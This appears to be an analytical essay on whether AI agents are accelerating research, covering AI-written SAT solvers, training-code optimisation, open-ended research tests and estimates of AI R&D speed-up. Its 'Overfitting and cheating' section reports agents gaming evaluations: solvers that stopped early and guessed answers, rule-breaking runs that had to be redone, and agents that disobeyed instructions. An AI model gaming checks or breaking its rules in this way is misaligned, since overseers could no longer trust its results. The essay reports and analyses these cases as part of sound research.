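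Yu and colleagues call the 2025 winners "human-designed", but AI had helped develop the champion. In *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution and Large Language Model Collaboration*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe using three language models to improve Kissat: one analysed strategies, one proposed new ones and one wrote the code. For the winning version, the models mainly changed a single function. In the official results, that version solved ten more satisfiable problems than the runner-up and four fewer unsatisfiable ones. Because AI helped develop the champion, the runner-up, from Armin Biere's group, is the better benchmark for human work. SATLUTION beat it by 16 problems.

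In the SAT Museum comparison, the number of 2022 competition problems solved rose by about seven a year between the solvers of 2008 and 2021. At that rate, 16 problems represent about two years of progress. If the problems in the two sets are comparable, SATLUTION was therefore about two years ahead of the best human-made solver of 2025. It started from the solvers of 2024, so it made about three years of progress at the human pace. The performance tests took about three days. Even if planning, coding and checking had stretched every cycle to a full day, the project would have lasted ten weeks, which is about 15 times the human pace. This figure is very rough, because the problem sets differ and the length of a cycle is a guess.

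On the 2024 problems, the solvers improved rapidly in the first five to ten cycles. Progress then slowed, and the agents needed about 50 cycles to overtake the 2025 winner. The Jones law predicts this pattern after a sudden rise in effort. But some of the early improvement was a one-off gain from combining the strengths of the five original solvers, which came from separate teams. Anyone willing to merge the teams' work could have made the same gain.

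Besides choosing the starting point, people built the system that tested each solver, chose the measures of success, and wrote rules covering basic SAT methods, safe programming and forbidden shortcuts. In a preliminary trial without these rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed and 8 produced much worse solvers. In the main run, the same kinds of problems affected at most 24 versions in 70 cycles. The agents depended on the rules, but writing them did not require great expertise, since Yu and colleagues describe their own knowledge of solver internals as limited.

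### One solver for each kind of problem

In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University had agents write a new solver from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas. A general-purpose solver works only from a long list of logical conditions, whereas a specialised solver can use the structure of the problem behind them. For example, one family encodes the task of placing rooks on a chessboard. Its solver detects the chessboard structure and shows that there are more rooks than the rows can hold, much as in the pigeonhole puzzle that ordinary solvers fail to solve.

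The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with no general web access. Each had two hours to work and up to ten test runs, and saw results for 80% of the formulas in its family. Green and colleagues used the other 20% to compare each finished specialist with whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on that family. The specialists scored better in 64% of families. Across all families, their scores were 12 times as good on average, or 5 times as good counting the time needed to check the answers.

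These ratios combine speed-ups with a penalty for unsolved formulas. The score is the average solving time, but a formula that a solver cannot finish within 600 seconds counts as 1,200 seconds. A specialist that solves such a formula in one second therefore gets a 1,200-fold improvement on it. Koch and colleagues left out problems of this kind when they measured optimisation solvers, so their averages are more conservative. Checking proofs can also cancel a gain. One specialist scored 917 times better than the best older solver before its proofs had to be checked, and nearly four times worse than that solver afterwards.

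Producing a specialist took an hour and a half and cost $37 on average. The whole study used about $25,000 worth of language-model time and over five years of processor time for testing. On average, the first version took 28 minutes, cost $11 and was 1.7 times as good as the older solvers. By the end of a run, the specialist was 4.4 times as good. This average covers three attempts per family, while the headline figures use the best attempt. The first $11 produced about 0.8 doublings in performance and the next $26 about 1.4, so the return per dollar fell by roughly 30%. That is a mild decline, but runs were limited to two hours, so the study doesn't show what would have happened with much more effort. A specialist's potential gain depended mostly on the family of problems and only slightly on the effort.

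Erdil and colleagues assume a rough rate of one doubling every two years for SAT. At that rate, general-purpose solvers would take nearly five years to improve fivefold. The solvers' recent progress may be slower, since the 2024 winner was the best of the last four winners on 32% of the families, but the 2026 winner was the best on only 21%.

But each specialised solver handles only one kind of formula, so these solvers are not five years ahead on the trend for general-purpose solvers. Experts already knew that specialised solvers could be much faster and had written some for uses such as code-breaking, but for most uses a faster solver was not worth an expert's time. When it costs $37, it is often worth making, at least for someone with thousands of similar formulas to solve. Cheap research labour can therefore produce improvements that people knew about but had not pursued, and a forecast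 based on past general-purpose solvers would miss them.

The benefits were smaller in real applications. Green and colleagues tried specialists in five existing systems. On new tasks, the specialists beat the systems' own tools in only two of the five, both of which check whether two circuits are equivalent. The other three systems had advantages the specialists lacked, such as reusing work from one formula to the next.

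Green's team also combined over a hundred early specialist solvers into one general-purpose solver, which they say won "the SAT track" of the 2026 competition. The overall title in the main track went to Kissat combined with a symmetry tool. The team's win was probably for satisfiable formulas only, and perhaps only among AI-made entries. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page lists separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which cannot win the regular prizes. If the organisers keep this rule, the competition will provide a yearly comparison of human and AI developers on the same machines and problems, which the older record could not.

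### Optimisation solvers and chess engines

There is less evidence from other kinds of solver. In *MILP-Evo* (2026), a language model rewrites two parts of SCIP, a mixed integer programming solver. One part chooses which variable to split the problem on. The other selects cuts, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional solutions. The system keeps new versions based on how well SCIP solves problems with them, not on the model's own assessment of its code. Rewriting these two parts is a more limited task than improving a complete solver, and Koch's 50-fold gain was for complete solvers.

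*Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs* (2025) is about scheduling jobs on a single machine. On both small and large problems, its best AI-written rule consistently beat traditional rules of thumb and was competitive with exact methods. Such a rule finds a good schedule quickly but cannot prove that no better one exists, so it doesn't replace a solver.

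In *LLM2SMT* (2026), an agent wrote an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to statements about things like numbers and functions. For one type of statement, it solved nearly as many test problems as z3 and cvc5, two mature human-written solvers. The hardest part was generating proofs, which took significant human guidance and still fails on some problems.

*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) studies agents writing chess engines in different programming languages. By the agents' own estimates, engines in mainstream languages improved steadily during a session and then levelled off at 2,000 to 2,200 Elo. On human rating scales, that is the level of a strong club player, below the human-built machine that beat the world champion in 1997. The agents had one session per engine, while Stockfish has had more than a decade of work and centuries of processor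 time, so the result is weak evidence about how well agents would do with Stockfish's resources. It shows that agents can quickly rebuild decades-old techniques, but not that they can improve the best engines.

### Overfitting and cheating

Programs overfit when they do well on the problems used to develop them and worse on others. The risk is larger with automated developers because they can try so many changes that some will help by chance. The specialists show little sign of overfitting. Green and colleagues found that a typical solver's score was 1% worse on the held-out formulas than on those the agent had worked with. Large differences were about equally common in both directions, which suggests that luck explains most of them.

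The worst failure came from one unfamiliar formula in a graph-colouring family. Someone had shuffled its variables and conditions, and it happened to be in the held-out set. The specialist's score was 10,000 times worse than the best older solver's, but 14 times better with that formula removed. A user who runs specialists would want a general-purpose solver as a backup.

Earlier systems changed only selected parts of a solver and tailored them to each set of problems. *AutoSAT* outperformed MiniSat, an old and simple solver, on 12 of 19 problem sets, but beat the much stronger Kissat on only 4. *Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) also adapts the solver to each set. *DaSAThco* (2025) treats this tailoring as a limitation and tries to train once for many kinds of problem. A company that checks the same kind of circuit every day benefits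 from a tailored solver, but gains from tailoring are a poor measure of progress in SAT solving generally.

Agents also look for ways to score well without solving the problem. In the trial without rules, some of SATLUTION's agents wrote solvers that stopped early and guessed that a formula was satisfiable. The proof checks caught these solvers. Yu and colleagues also kept the competition's main score from the agents until after cycle 33, fearing they would find tricks to raise it. Before then, the agents worked mostly on unsatisfiable problems, the easiest way to increase the number solved. When the score became part of their feedback, they shifted to satisfiable ones. Green's team read every agent's record, found seven runs that broke the rules, and redid those runs.

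Human developers also tune their solvers to benchmarks, so the historical record also has this problem. SAT is an unusually favourable case because a wrong answer is easy to detect. In fields without such a check, a reported gain from thousands of automated attempts deserves more suspicion than the same gain from a few human ones.

### Inherited ideas

The agents relied heavily on human research. Green and colleagues used language models to classify the methods in nearly 500,000 lines of the agents' code, and concluded that the specialists had won by picking suitable methods from decades of published work and implementing them efficiently, not by inventing algorithms. SATLUTION built its solvers on other people's code, and one of their techniques, symmetry breaking, came from one of the original five. Both SATLUTION and the 2025 champion started from Kissat, one of Biere's solvers. In July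 2026 the SAT Competition gave Biere an award for writing open-source solvers that became the basis of many winners, according to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals*.

Human teams also build on shared code, as the names of recent winners show, so this alone does not make the AI results less impressive. A lot of existing knowledge may still be unused. Developers of general-purpose solvers have had little reason to maintain a technique that helps with only a few kinds of formula, so many published ideas have never reached a leading solver. Agents could work through this backlog for years. After that, progress would depend on new ideas, and none of these projects shows how quickly agents would find them.

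People are still finding new ones. Satsuma, the symmetry tool in the 2026 winner, earned its developers a best-paper award at that year's SAT conference, according to SAtRes. At a workshop before the conference, a group including Johannes Fichte, who ran the experiment with old computers and new solvers, presented AI agents that work out which original problem a formula encodes. Many of Green's specialists start by doing the same.

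### Training code

Code that trains AI systems matters more for the feedback loop than SAT solvers do. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model the same program, which trains a small AI system, and asks for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. The results below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*:

| Who did the work | Speed-up | Doublings |
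|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | about 3-fold | 1.6 |
| A skilled person, in four to eight hours | 4-fold | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 52-fold | 5.7 |

The best result rose 17-fold in eleven months. Every model starts again from the same slow program, so the rise shows how much better the models became at this kind of work, not how much faster Anthropic's training code became. Mythos Preview is also not 13 times as productive as a person. It achieved almost three times as many doublings as the person did in four to eight hours. The later doublings were probably harder, and nobody has said how far a person would get in a month. The two rates cannot be compared directly without knowing how much time and computation each model used.

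A 52-fold gain also means that the starting program ran at less than 2% of the speed that turned out to be possible. Code that a company spends hundreds of millions of dollars running is unlikely to be so inefficient and, like an efficient kernel, may have little room left for improvement. The test is therefore good evidence that AI can do a well-defined optimisation task better than a person with a day to spend, but weak evidence about how much faster a company's real training runs could become.

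### Open research questions

In all the cases so far, people supplied a clear target and a quick way to measure progress. A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 gave AI agents more freedom. The agents investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and they designed every experiment themselves. In roughly a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation.

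The agents put in about ten times as many hours as the two people, who would have spent about 80 hours between them at 40 hours a week each. Even so, getting that much labour for about $18,000 is the kind of change premise 3 describes. But the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", in Anthropic's words, so the nearly perfect score had much less practical value. People had also chosen the question and written the scoring rules.

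In a harder test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), independent researchers Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The answers had not been published, so the agents could not remember them or look them up. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and general-purpose software, with only a few adjustments for AI research. They did all the engineering and wrote a paper on each question. The researchers who had submitted the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. As a check, Kirgis and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions and got similar results.

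Two papers are a very small sample. NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of its submissions, so if the reviewers applied its usual standard, two papers chosen at random would both fail more than half the time. The reviewers knew the subject deeply, but having answered the same question themselves might have made them hard to satisfy. The rejections are informative because of the problems behind them, which better engineering alone would not fix. Kirgis and colleagues examined the agents' full records and found that agents had disobeyed instructions and that certain kinds of failure kept recurring.

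GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the SAT specialists. For $37, it could usually beat the world's best solvers on a narrow class of formulas, where each attempt got a score and a program checked the answers. But it did not produce an acceptable paper on an open question, where it had to judge for itself whether a result was worth reporting.

There is some evidence that this kind of judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked different models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the one from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone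 wrong, a score above 50% does not mean that the model has better judgement overall. The rise between the two models is more meaningful, although the judge was an AI model from the same family.

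## Whether AI development as a whole has sped up

If AI agents can improve a SAT solver in weeks, the companies that use them all day might also be improving their own models faster than before. Effort (how much research work AI does), output (how much code and how many experiments that work produces) and the rate at which models improve need separate measurements, because the extra work could go into code that nobody needed, or improvements could be getting harder to find just as quickly. AI companies supply nearly all the figures for effort and output. Outsiders have measured the rate in two ways, and one shows a steady pace while the other shows a near doubling.

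### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an "R&D Automation Index", which rates AI's part in the company's own research and development. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI has no part in a task, to 5, where no human does. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI at level 3 does large chunks of a task under close human direction, while at level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt and a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so nearly all of the rise came between March and August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

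IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model chose the level, so Anthropic's models rated their own contribution. The July task list may also include work that people took on only because AI had made it easy.

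A share of this kind can also rise much faster than productivity. Suppose AI gets slightly better at every task each month, so people spend a little less time directing it. The index doesn't change until a task crosses from close direction to supervision, and then many may cross at about the same time. Anthropic also borrowed the scale from a young project. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Epoch AI describes its list of more than sixty research tasks as a best first attempt.

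OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI computation a day at list prices.

But an hour of agent time can contain very little work. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an Anthropic study found that by August the agents an employee directed were working six times as many hours as the employee. But agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer. If the sixfold figure counts whole sessions, the agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per human hour. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems made up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.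 Human attention was evidently becoming scarce, as it does in any project that is only partly automated.

Agents also seem to run out of easy improvements sooner than humans do when given more time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars of spending. Interviews with human contributors suggested that their labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is only suggestive.

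### Code and experiments

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

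Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Without AI, though, Anthropic would presumably have left the errors unfixed, so the fixes probably saved little time on model development.

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. They also had much more computing power, which alone would have allowed more experiments. More than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures.

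The closest thing to an overall productivity figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research showing that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR's own survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, gave a figure of 1.4 to 2 times.

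### A steady index and a near doubling

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score for each AI model. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Epoch's September 2026 update puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. So the pace rose once and then stayed roughly constant.

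Research done by AI can hardly explain that one rise, which began ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The trend line stayed straight while agents went from a novelty to doing much of the daily work. The technology writer Ramez Naam similarly argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that automation has increased without a continuing rise in the rate of progress.

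Naam makes a good argument against the view that a runaway process is already visible. The argument is weaker as evidence that AI contributes little, because under the Jones law even a constant rate of progress requires growing effort. AI may have supplied that growth, and progress might have slowed without it.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI.

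METR published the most detailed outside estimate on 5 November 2026, after working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its researchers interviewed staff and saw information about training and computing power, as well as test results for unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports the main results. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that progress was between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

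These results contradict Anthropic's earlier statements less than they appear to. If the pace rose by 90% and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double.

The conflict with Epoch's straight line is harder to resolve. Epoch follows the best model from any company, so one company can accelerate for a while without changing the overall trend, especially if it is catching up. METR's data also ran into October and included models that the public had not seen. The two indexes are built from different tests, and the same progress can look steady in one unit and accelerating in another, as Grace found with chess engines.

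METR mentions other reasons for doubt. Anthropic's index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and models may have improved more on these tasks than on others. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Epoch's index gives little support to the second reason, since nearly all of METR's baseline period falls after the April 2024 rise.

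Readers cannot check most of the evidence because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of what METR considered the best support for its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up research, and he promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

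### Staff and chips grew too

AI's share of any speed-up is hard to work out because companies were also adding people and computers. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the number of staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year.

Suppose that over one year a company doubles its staff and triples its experiment compute, while AI doubles what each person gets done. Effective labour rises fourfold. If labour and compute matter equally, each with an exponent of 0.5, total research effort rises by √(4 × 3), or 3.5-fold, compared with 2.4-fold without AI, so AI added 41%. If the exponents are instead 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute, effort rises 3.3-fold with AI and 2.7-fold without it, so AI added only 23%. The company's records would look the same in both cases,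 and nobody has measured the exponents.

METR concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, but described the 80% attributed to AI as highly uncertain. The figure is at least plausible. Davidson and Houlden assume that the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so four times the labour would double it. They also assume that software makes up half of all AI progress, so total progress would become 1.5 times as fast. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but the models were not improving 12 times as fast.

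A sudden interruption of research could help separate the causes, much as an unexpected loan of computers would have done for Stockfish. OpenAI had such an interruption in August 2026, when new security rules restricted work on its Astra model. The chips assigned to that class of model fell by a further 59% in the following week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline, so overall experiments didn't drop enough for anyone to measure the effect.

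### A threshold of 15% per index point

Even a lasting doubling would not show that the acceleration sustains itself, because the numbers of staff and chips are still growing. Cunningham and colleagues use the available data to estimate how close the feedback loop is to sustaining an acceleration without that growth. It can do so if three quantities multiply to more than 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to software efficiency.

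They take the returns to research first. Software efficiency roughly triples each year, and so does research effort, judging by the growth of staff and chips. Dividing the two growth rates gives

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

The estimate of how much capability rises as software improves comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computation. The Epoch index rises by about 6.5 points for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of computation. Assuming that better software has the same effect as more computation, doubling software efficiency raises the index by 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points.

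The response of research effort is the unknown. For the product to reach 1, each index point has to raise effort by

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15, or about 15%

If each extra point made research about 15% more productive, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency would roughly double research effort. With returns of 1, doubling research effort would eventually double efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to it from Opus 4.7 made its research 15% more productive.

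To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as the staff poll suggests, each point was worth

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

A doubling of software efficiency would then raise research effort by just under 50%. The product of the three quantities is about 0.56, well below 1. The staff would have had to become about nine times as productive to average 15% a point.

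A loop of this strength can still make progress much faster. Let P be the product, g the growth rate of software efficiency and n the growth rate of effort from people and chips. Leaving aside growth in training compute, AI adds (P/r)·g to the growth of effort, so in the long run

g = r·(n + (P/r)·g), which gives g = r·n / (1 − P)

With P at 0.56, software progress eventually becomes 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the loop, so METR's near doubling is compatible with a loop well below the threshold. If the numbers of people and chips stopped growing, n would be zero and progress would fade. The two results are not fully independent, since METR employs Cunningham and Whitfill.

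### How firm the two percentages are

The assumption that software efficiency triples each year may be much too low. Anson Ho's tenfold estimate, in his essay for Epoch AI, comes with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Leaving the other inputs alone, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly growth of software efficiency | Returns to research | Threshold per index point |
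|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4% |

At Ho's best guess, the estimated 9% would already exceed the threshold. The index can be used to check that guess. If each unit of the logarithm is worth 6.5 points, tripling efficiency every year while training compute grows 4.5-fold should add about 17 points a year, close to the observed 14 or 15. Tenfold growth in efficiency with the same growth in compute should add 25, far more than observed, but with no growth in training compute it should add 15. Ho believes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, so his guess could be right. Data on training compute since 2024 would settle the matter, but companies have released little of it.

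A higher estimate of recent software progress must also be paired with a recent estimate of research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they don't know how much of the budget goes to coding agents. If total effort now grows sixfold a year, tenfold software progress implies a threshold of 12% instead of 7%.

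Dividing one growth rate by another is valid only if progress is steady, and the same shortcut made Stockfish's returns look almost three times too high. An error of that size here would put the threshold about three times higher. The 6.5 points may also be wrong. Newer models tend to have both more computation and better software, so a comparison that doesn't adjust for their dates would count some of the software gains as gains from computation.

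Most of the problems with the 9% make it too high. The fourfold figure is self-reported and covers only labour, which is one input to research. If labour and compute matter equally, fourfold labour doubles research effort, which lowers the 9% a point to 4%. The respondents were also judging Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run up to Opus 4.8.

On the other hand, the 9% may understate the recent gain per point, because it is an average over 16 points and AI's usefulness has probably not risen evenly. If staff had become 1.5 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after all sixteen, each of the first ten would have raised productivity by 4% and each of the last six by 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising lately and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Testing this would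 require comparing researchers' productivity with successive models, rather than asking them once how much faster they are than they would be without AI.
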